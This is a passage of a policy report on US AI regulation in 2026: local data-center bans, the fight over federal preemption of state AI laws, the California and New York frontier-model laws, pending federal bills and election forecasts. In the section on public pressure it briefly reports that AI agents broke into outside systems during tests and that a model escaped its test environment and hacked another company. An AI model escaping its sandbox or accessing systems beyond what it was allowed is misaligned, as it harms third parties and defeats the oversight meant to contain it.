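The *tax breaks* that states once used to attract data centers have become expensive. Georgia estimates they cost it $2.5 billion in a single year, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion. The governors of Illinois and Arizona, both Democrats who used to support such incentives, want to pause or end them, according to Viral Trends Report's *How data centers became the new midterms bogeyman* (2026). Repeal is often partial. In 2025 Minnesota ended a sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity but extended the one for their equipment to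 35 years.

*Electricity pricing rules* are meant to make data centers pay the costs they cause. Since 2025, large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers if a developer requests a new power line and then leaves. South Dakota passed two laws in March 2026 that make large data centers cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch.

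The federal equivalent is President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promise to supply their own power. The pledge is voluntary, and 61% of voters want Congress to make it binding, according to the Rainey Center. In August, Representative Josh Riley, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that would require data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they need.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have gone furthest, with a bill that would halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress adopts national safeguards on AI. The bill explicitly uses limits on construction as a way to control the technology. It has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029, because it would need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of Trump, who has accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty. Democrats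 are also divided, partly because some trade unions want the construction jobs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Will the local rules last?

Moratoriums are the weakest of these rules because they are designed to expire. Officials usually adopt them to give themselves time to write permanent rules, so their lasting effect depends on what replaces them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a trend toward governments acting before any developer has proposed a project. Acting early may help the rules survive, because no company has yet spent money there or hired lawyers to defend a site.

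A company that has a site may sue a local government that blocks its project. When Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland, the developer and landowners sued, and a settlement let construction go ahead (California Insider, *AI data centers top of mind for voters as midterms approach*, 2026). A township with a small legal budget has strong reasons to settle even if it might win.

State governments are a larger threat to local limits on data centers. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking, and the state legislature overrode the ban the following spring. A state that wants data center investment could do the same to local limits. For now, legislators who tried it would be overruling their own voters on an issue with 76% opposition, which Texas legislators didn't face in 2015. The risk of an override will grow if public attention fades.

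The federal government can avoid local rules more easily than it can repeal them, because local zoning mostly doesn't apply on federal land. A 2025 executive order opened federal land to data centers and promised faster approvals, according to Moneywise.

The bans also face economic pressure. Among people who want a data center in their area, 55% mention jobs and 13% mention tax revenue, according to Gallup. A town that gave up new tax revenue in 2026 may regret it in the next recession, especially if a neighboring town accepted the project and can cut its property taxes. But a data center that is never built has no workers or suppliers to lobby for it, so a ban's opponents are mostly outsiders.

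The permanent bans are more likely to last than the AI laws that Colorado and Europe cut back. The bans are already in force, they cost a town almost nothing to enforce, and the residents who petitioned for them would notice an attempt to repeal them. Electricity pricing rules may last even longer, because developers sign contracts for a decade or more and all other customers benefit from the rules.

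### Do limits on buildings limit AI?

The rules most likely to last probably constrain AI least. Suppose a data center campus costs $40 billion, most of it for chips, and uses one gigawatt of power continuously. At $80 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years. A rule that raised the price of electricity by 25% would add about $900 million over those five years, or 2% of the total cost, which would not make any developer abandon a leading AI model.

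A ban costs the developer more, mainly because it has to move. The 530 local governments with restrictions are under 2% of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. Local opposition has force because only some of the rest have spare grid capacity and suitable land. A developer that loses a site with a grid connection may wait years for another connection. Chips that stay useful for about five years lose a fifth of that time for each year they sit idle, unless the developer can install them elsewhere.

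The bans also apply mostly to the largest sites, often above 25 megawatts, the kind companies use to train their most advanced models. If several states with good power supplies blocked new campuses at once, training could slow or move abroad. Nothing on that scale has happened yet, and the companies' spending is still at a record high.

Even a successful ban on data centers does not regulate what companies do with the computers they have. A developer that moves its campus from Ohio to another state can train the same model there, with or without safety tests.

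## The contest over national AI law in the United States

Local bans affect where companies build data centers, so rules on the models themselves have to come from state legislatures or Congress. Several states have passed such rules, but Congress has not. Since 2025, much of the debate over AI in Congress has been about whether to stop states from regulating it.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main budget bill by one vote. The bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which drew so little notice that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

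Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because senators can't filibuster one, but every provision in such a bill has to be mainly about money. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband grants. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The bill added $500 million to the broadband program, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording put the program's full $42 billion at risk for states that kept enforcing their AI laws.

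Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. So did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* notes. Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including those on child safety and a Tennessee law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Critics pointed out that states could still lose the power to enforce a law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision.

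The Senate approved the deletion 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

The margin makes the result look more secure than it was, because once the provision was going to lose, senators had no reason to go on record defending it. Republicans had 53 seats, so four defections were enough to remove the provision if every Democrat opposed it. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. The head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group on the other side, also thought until hours before the vote that the moratorium might survive (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

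### Further attempts to override the states

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Many Republicans in the states objected again. The final bill did not preempt state laws, but it included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, which Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes.

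On December 11, while the defense bill was still in Congress, Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. Since a president can't override state law alone, the order relies on lawsuits, money and existing agency powers. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gives the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and makes states with listed laws ineligible for part of the remaining broadband money. It also tells two other agencies to consider whether federal rules could displace some state laws. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025) concluded that the practical effect would depend on the courts and those agencies. The order's clearest result so far is in Colorado, where the Justice Department later joined the lawsuit against the state's AI Act, which the order criticizes.

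The order also asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. Opponents had been most united on some of these subjects. In March 2026 the White House published its proposal, a seven-part national framework mentioned in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. The framework's recommendations were not binding.

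The proposals in Congress changed more than the White House's position did:

| When | Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Budget bill | Nearly all AI rules, for ten years | None | Senate removed it |
| Late 2025 | Defense bill | No agreed text | None | Leaders dropped it |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Laws on the development of models, for three years | Published safety plans | Opposed from several sides |
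| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, original version | Laws on catastrophic risk, with no end date | Transparency, incident reports and independent assessments | Its Democratic sponsor revised it |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Not law |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the September draft, citing a Reuters report. In 2025, supporters of preemption offered almost nothing in exchange for ending state rules, but a year later they were offering federal rules stricter than any state's. Their aims may not have changed much, but they had learned that preemption alone couldn't pass.

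### The state laws at stake

California tried to regulate the most advanced models first. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and created a new state agency to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he vetoed the bill, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53.

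New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order. Legislators had first agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of the most advanced models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 |
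| Safety plan | Required, with outside audits | Required and public, no audit | Required and public, no audit |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No | No; the legislature's version had one |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

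For a model that cost $100 million to train, the largest first penalty under SB 1047 would have been about $10 million. Under SB 53 it is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to its main duties. One strong feature of SB 53 is that a company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published plan.

Illinois has since become the third state with a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on that approach.

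These are a small part of what preemption could affect. In July 2025 states had nearly 100 AI laws in force and were considering nearly 1,000 more, on many subjects such as faked images, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills, and none became law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that even a bill against using AI impersonation for fraud, which few voters would oppose, had not advanced past introduction by August 2026.

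### Agreement on what to stop

Opponents of the moratorium had different reasons, any one of which was enough for a no vote. Republican governors defended their states' authority, and attorneys general defended the laws they enforce. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot maker over her son's suicide, wanted companies to stay accountable for harm to children. Nashville's music industry wanted to protect singers. People worried about human extinction from AI also opposed the moratorium, although few state laws then in force dealt with that risk.

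The Great American AI Act of June 2026 was the first serious test of whether these groups could agree on the text of a law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, much as California already did. It would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year to test models, and required companies to disclose mass layoffs connected with AI. In exchange, it would have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

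A commission of House Democrats rejected the draft on the day it came out, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". The ACLU, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed its preemption clause. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the focus on catastrophic risk but thought states had already done more for children and consumers, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Industry groups objected too, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but planned to look to Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte.

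Some of this was a dispute over who should lead. Hashim and Irwin (2026) explain in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Trahan had gone ahead without the Democratic leadership, which was preparing its own plan for 2027. But there was also real disagreement over content. Bernie Sanders, for example, proposed that the federal government take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies and use its votes to block harmful decisions. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Trump was also interested in public stakes, though mainly as a way to share the profits. Sanders later joined Representative Greg Casar in proposing a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

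The FRONTIER Act shows the problem most clearly. The July version, with Obernolte as lead sponsor, overrode some state laws, which many Democrats wouldn't accept. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking. So far, the clause on preempting state laws has determined which party's members would sign. Adam Thierer, an analyst who favors light regulation, has said there will be no national deal unless Cantwell gets "serious about preemption".

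### Money and the midterms

Both sides also tried to change who sits in Congress, mainly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates they support.

Leading the Future, the industry's $100 million network, wanted one national standard instead of many state ones. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, supports candidates in both parties who favor safety rules. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. One of Public First's founders, Brad Carson, also led Americans for Responsible Innovation, so that organization's criticism of federal bills comes from one side of this contest.

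The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. Bores lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress despite Public First's support. The industry did worse in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favorable to AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. Neither result is strong evidence of what voters think of AI law, because outside spending is only one of many influences on a race. Super PACs also affect politicians they never target, since a legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk. Groups on both sides are expected to spend far more in 2028.

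Control of the committees matters more. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. A chair can block a vote on a bill, as Cantwell helped do with the 2022 privacy bill, so a law that only overrides state laws now has very little chance before 2029. A strict law would still be hard to pass, because it would need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and, unless Trump signs it, many more to override a veto.

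Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) describes a Democratic Party that expects to act when it takes over. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would first push through their own bill in the weeks after the election. Hashim and Irwin thought neither party's bills would pass before the end of the year.

### What was pending in early December 2026

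As of December 4, three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic had also drafted a bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that the company would rewrite the clause on state laws because it was "not precise enough". The White House accord of September 29 is a separate set of company promises.

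| | Main requirement | Who checks the models | Stronger state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations | Stay in force | House bill with no Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organizations | Stay in force | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
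| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety standards, and liability for harm that models do to third parties by unintended actions | Government evaluators inside the companies | Stay in force | House draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation; the government can block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who need no license | Some overridden | Circulated privately, under revision |
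| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31 | Auditors the companies hire | Not affected | Signed, voluntary |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The government's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in July 2027, that would be January 2029, just as a new president took office. Colorado's AI Act and the EU's high-risk rules were both cut back before they took effect.

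None of the bills is law yet, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, so the bills published in December are mostly opening positions for 2027.

The accord doesn't bind anyone either. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier in the month he signed it. A White House task force then set the deadlines. Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to the December 31 date, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The accord provides no legal penalty for missing a deadline, and companies that choose and pay their own auditors have some influence over what the auditors look for.

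State law could make part of the accord binding. If a company wrote its promise of an outside audit into the safety plan it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking the promise. Companies therefore have a reason to leave such promises out of their plans.

In 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to Rep. Lieu's office. The binding order needed no new statute and, at least while it applied, constrained a developer more than SB 53 has. But such orders depend entirely on what an administration wants. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) calls on Congress to tighten export law so that presidents can't act arbitrarily against one company. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect write the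 administration's current practice on new models into law.

### Was it public pressure?

Public hostility probably explains less of this activity than its timing suggests. When the Senate removed the moratorium in 2025, the visible pressure came from state officials, parents and organized groups. Even a year later, hardly anyone named AI as the country's main problem.

The evidence for public pressure is better in 2026. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) attributes the Democratic bills of early June to voters' worries about AI's effect on their communities. But Congress's mood changed most in September, when several other things also happened. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could threaten human existence, and the resignation went viral. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI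 paused training of its most capable models, and companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

Politicians who introduced bills mostly pointed to these causes:

- Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, wrote that experts and executives were "delivering a clear message" about the risks. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also mentions Congress's failure on social media, but not polls, in making the case for acting quickly.
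- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, justified a bill requiring an emergency shutdown switch by two security incidents. In one, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Their announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported the requirement.
- Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to a July letter, which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed, asking the government to help develop ways to pace AI development.

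Politicians' stated reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them, because citing expert warnings sounds better than citing angry voters. The content of the bills is better evidence of expert influence. Voters complain mostly about jobs, children and data centers, while the strongest bills deal with evaluators inside laboratories and the speed of automated research, ideas that came from specialists. Public hostility may have made it safer to introduce such bills.

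The causes also overlap. That fall, AI rose quickly among voters' priorities, and the warnings may have contributed to both that rise and the change in Congress.

Some people doubt the warnings. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, and argue that existing laws would be enough. A financial motive is plausible, but it doesn't explain the employees' letter very well, since a slowdown could cost many of the signers money. It also doesn't change what the models did to other companies' systems. If the companies do have that motive, they could stop asking for regulation once their finances improve, and Congress would lose one of its main reasons to act.

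Even in September, the pressure on Congress to regulate AI had limits. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick path to a law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month.

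### Would a federal law be weaker than the state laws?

One worry is that only a weak law that the industry accepts can pass. State legislation supports this. Companies fought SB 1047, and California's governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans of a kind that several were already writing. New York's governor removed the ban on dangerous releases from the RAISE Act and cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

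But industry consent also has advantages. Companies that accept a law are less likely to sue over it or lobby for its repeal, as they did in Colorado. AI companies also disagree about which laws to accept, as the rival super PACs show. The federal proposals have become much stricter since Amodei and other executives asked for regulation, and the December bills would give the government more power over releases than SB 1047 would have. The worry applies more to the laws that have passed than to the bills that haven't, but a bill usually gets weaker on its way to 60 votes.

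The other worry is that a weak federal law would override stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised it against the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The bill relied on private organizations to assess companies' safety work, and the group expected that market to take years to set up. Preemption would have started immediately and had no end date, so developers could have gone years without either outside assessments or the state rules that the law replaced. The group also feared that courts would read the preemption clause too broadly and strike down state laws that protect patients and consumers.

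The bill's sponsors saw the same clause as its main benefit. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised "clear, uniform" standards in place of fifty state ones, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told Cruz in 2025 that complying with 50 sets of rules was hard to imagine. That problem is still small for frontier safety, because only three states have such laws and they are similar. The loss from preemption would also be small at first, because California and New York require little that a federal law wouldn't. But states would lose the chance to go further after an accident, when Congress might again be unable to act.

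That loss would matter most if a weak law also satisfied the public. Schonander and MacCarthy want Congress to pass narrow laws on catastrophic risk and consumer protection, partly to calm the backlash, and point out that presidents can cancel executive orders at any time. They doubt that these laws alone would reassure people. If the laws did, the thermostatic model predicts that demand for further rules would fall soon after the signing, while the assessors were still setting up.

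## What the cases imply for a forecast

A weak federal law could calm the public, but most of the precedents stalled before Congress passed one. The table counts the delay from when hostility became widespread or from the event that set it off.

| Case | Did hostility persist? | Did salience rise? | Did binding law follow? | How long after? | Did it survive? | What carried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
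| Nuclear power | Yes, for years after 1979 | After accidents, otherwise locally | Federal licensing reform, state moratoriums | 4 to 6 years | Yes, for decades | Hearings, courts, state votes |
| Free trade | No | Little, outside unions | Tariffs, by presidential order | 18 years | Partly: the 2018 tariffs on China did | A candidate, and powers Congress had already granted |
| Social media | Yes | Among parents and attorneys general | Narrow federal laws, broader state ones | Months (California) to 8 years (Meta settlement) | California's privacy law has | A threatened ballot measure, lawsuits |
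| Police facial recognition | Doubtful: most people wanted limits, not bans | For about a year | City and state bans | Months | Most city bans did, both state bans fell | City councils |
| Colorado's AI Act | Yes, nationally | No | Yes | 18 months after ChatGPT | No | Legislators, with few people watching |
| EU AI Act | No comparable polls | Mainly over sexual images | Yes | The Commission proposed it before ChatGPT | Partly: high-risk duties postponed | EU institutions |
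| Data centers | Yes, so far | Locally | Over 530 local restrictions | About a year | Too early | Zoning and petitions |

Restrictions came fastest where one institution, such as a city council or an attorney general, could act alone. A federal bill, by contrast, needs a committee chair, floor leaders in both chambers, 60 senators and the president. If five decision-makers each agree with 70% probability, independently of one another, the bill passes 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Opponents need only one refusal, so they win the other 83%. This probably explains much of why opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws won in 2025, while supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act still have no law.

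The laws that outlasted public attention had procedures that opponents could keep using or defenders who wanted the laws kept. Opponents of nuclear power could attend hearings, and industries protected by the tariffs on China asked for them to continue. When legislators replaced Colorado's AI Act, it had no defenders with as much to lose as those industries.

The cases give no consistent picture of how much public opinion matters. Tariffs came when most Americans liked trade, and Colorado cut back its law when most Americans wanted more regulation. The delays range from a few months to 18 years, so the table is nearly useless for predicting dates.

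### The backlashes that left less behind

People remember the backlashes against nuclear power and social media because they mattered, so a forecast built only on famous cases will overstate how often hostility becomes law. The next table adds seven cases, checked quickly and chosen for variety rather than systematically.

| Backlash | National or EU rule within six years? | State, local or member-state rule that lasted five years? |
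|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified (GM) food, Europe, 1990s | Yes: a halt on approvals from 1998, then strict labeling | Yes: 17 countries banned growing GM crops in 2015 |
| GM food, United States, 1990s | No: a mild labeling law came in 2016 | Yes: a few counties banned growing GM crops |
| Recombinant DNA research, 1976 | No statute | Yes: Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required permits since 1977 |
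| Human cloning, after Dolly the sheep in 1997 | No: the House twice passed a ban, the Senate never did | Yes: more than a dozen states |
| Violent video games, 1993 | No: the industry adopted its own ratings | No: the Supreme Court struck down California's law in 2011 |
| Sonic booms, 1967 | Yes: a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land | Not a local matter |
| Google Glass, the camera spectacles of 2013 | No | No |

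Among the four American precedents with enough history (nuclear power, trade, social media and police facial recognition), only nuclear power produced a broad national rule within six years. Adding the six American quick checks brings the count to two out of ten, which lowers the rate from 25% to 20%. Under a looser definition that included the TikTok law or the Take It Down Act, the count would be three. The true rate is probably lower, because this list leaves out backlashes that nobody wrote about.

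State and local rules did much better, lasting at least five years in six of the eight cases where states or towns had the power to act. That figure may overstate how widely the rules were adopted, though, because one town's rule is enough for a case to count as a success. If each of the roughly 39,000 local governments had an independent one in 10,000 chance of adopting a rule, the chance of at least one adoption would be 98%.

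GM food is the most useful of the added cases because the same technology raised similar worries in Europe and the United States. In Europe, a group of national governments could hold up approvals, and the companies selling the seeds were mostly American. In the United States, farmers were growing GM varieties on about half their soybean land by 1999. Around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they wanted labels on GM food, yet voters in four western states rejected labeling measures between 2012 and 2014, after food companies greatly outspent the supporters. Vermont's legislature passed a labeling law that took effect in July 2016, but within weeks Congress overrode it with a milder national standard, still in force, that lets companies put the information behind a scannable code. American AI has the same kind of domestic defenders as American soybeans did, and Vermont is the clearest precedent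 for a weak federal law that replaces a stricter state one and lasts.

### Where AI departs from the precedents

AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor or a supersonic airliner. A general ban is unlikely because it would take chatbots away from the half of American adults who use them. The range of uses also gives legislators many narrower subjects to regulate, such as children's chatbots or faked images.

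The speed of change is the strongest reason to distrust the base rate. *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, cites two studies in which the capabilities of leading models doubled about every four months. At that rate they would grow about 250-fold in 32 months, which is McGuire's figure for the 2028 election, and 23-fold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. A 23-fold gain on a test doesn't mean 23 times the disruption, but a law written for one generation of models could take effect several generations later. Fast change should also keep AI in the news, which makes the public more likely to see it as an important issue.

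AI executives are asking for rules, which utilities and food companies rarely did, so a law could pass without pressure from angry voters. But Mark Zuckerberg publicly asked for new rules on privacy, harmful content and elections in March 2019, and Congress has still not passed them.

Rivalry with China gives opponents of AI regulation an argument that critics of social media rarely had to answer. McGuire counters that keeping chips and models out of China's hands would give the United States room to regulate at home. Foreign competition also did not keep Congress from ending funding for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union were already flying theirs. Military stakes are higher for AI, so the China argument will probably carry more weight, especially with Republican senators whose votes a federal law needs.

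### What other forecasters expected

McGuire's main prediction is that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. McGuire expects job losses, hacking, government surveillance and autonomous weapons to become personal to voters by then, and the resulting pressure to overwhelm Washington's preference for leaving the industry alone. McGuire wrote this in 2026, after the White House published its framework in March, and acknowledged that AI did not appear on Gallup's list of voters' concerns.

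Others have made similar forecasts. AlterNet's *Democrats ignoring 'biggest political issue' of 2028 race* reports that Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, called AI the "biggest political issue" of 2028 in a February op-ed. Jason Chaffetz, a former Republican congressman, wrote for Fox News that month that it could be the biggest. In *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Gardels expects candidates to compete over how to share AI's wealth. The agreement across parties is some evidence for the forecast, but all three assume that large disruption arrives before November 2028.

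For McGuire to be right, AI would have to overtake prices, which about three times as many people as chose AI named as a top-five priority in October. Concern can rise that quickly. The share of Americans who named the coronavirus as the country's top problem went from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April, but by then the virus had closed most people's workplaces or schools. People who lose jobs to AI may tell a pollster that their problem is "unemployment", so McGuire could be right about the cause but wrong about what the polls will show. This reference's own estimate is a 15% chance that AI is the top issue in the 2028 exit polls.

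Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, made a more modest forecast. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, published early in the year, its analyst Noah Daponte-Smith expected AI to be "background music", amplifying worries about the economy without dominating the midterm campaign. That was about right nationally, since few voters named AI as what drove their vote. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, found voters angry that the world was "spinning faster" rather than about any one thing AI had done. The forecast was wrong for towns with data centers on the ballot, where the whole campaign was about them. The CBS News exit poll also complicates it, because data centers were a major factor for over half of voters.

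Daponte-Smith advised watching for a politician who does for AI what Trump did for trade. The trade case supports this, and Democrats are trying to fill that role. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports a count of posts and press releases by 21 possible presidential candidates. Their mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October, and technology became the second most common topic in their press releases, after jobs and the economy. A nonprofit that wants more regulation paid for the count, and much of the increase concerned data centers and phones in schools, not the safety of advanced models. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicted in May that anti-AI candidates would emerge in both parties. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, is the closest Republican example so far, but most of the party is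 stuck between worried voters and a president who embraces the industry.

Artificial Futures' *Artificial Debates* goes further and predicts a professional movement to ban AI outright. It argues that radical slogans spread more easily than moderate ones, that many voters already want such a movement, and that nobody has made a positive case for the technology. It cites Prohibition as proof that Americans will ban even something they like. Prohibition is a good precedent, but it suggests a slower process. The Anti-Saloon League, which led the campaign, began in 1893, and most states had banned alcohol by the time the national ban started in 1920. The ban lasted 13 years. Opponents of data centers may be at a stage similar to when the first counties banned alcohol.

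Big Technology's *AI's Public Relations Emergency* argued in May that the backlash against AI differs from the one against technology companies in the last decade, because those companies polled better than politicians did. AI polls worse than any major candidate, so politicians risk less by acting against it. The reasoning is sound, but political risk can't have been the main obstacle to legislation, since it was already low all summer and Congress passed nothing. The essay also said that talk of an AI "kill switch" might feature in 2028, and members of Congress introduced a bill for one within months.

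Predictions of a quick deal have been inaccurate. In March, David Sacks said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026) that Congress could pass a bipartisan law within months. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described "long odds" for a federal standard in 2026. By early December there was still no law.

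Prediction markets are thin on this subject, and their prices below are months old.

| Question | Date | Probability | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law regulating AI before January 2026 (RAND) | December 2025 | 1% | Only 19 days remained |
| Federal law regulating AI by January 2027 (Kalshi) | June 2026 | 17% | About $7,100 traded in all |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws by January 3, 2027 (Manifold) | November 2025 | 38% | Play money; counts narrow preemption |
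| Same question (Manifold) | March 2026 | 24% | Same |
| New federal safety requirement by statute or executive order in 2026 (Manifold) | January 2026 | 37% | A handful of traders |

The figures come from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, and two Manifold questions, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* and *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. The ClearMarket page tracks Kalshi's prices, and the second Manifold question is copied from the forecasting site Metaculus.

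Kalshi's 17% covered 212 days. At the same daily chance, the probability of a law between early December 2026 and the end of 2028 would be 49%. That is at best a rough upper limit, because Kalshi counts several kinds of restriction besides a duty on frontier developers, and half a year has since passed without a law.

### The four links with numbers

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates; no published source gives them. Each has a central figure and a range. Readers who disagree with an estimate can change it and redo the multiplication.

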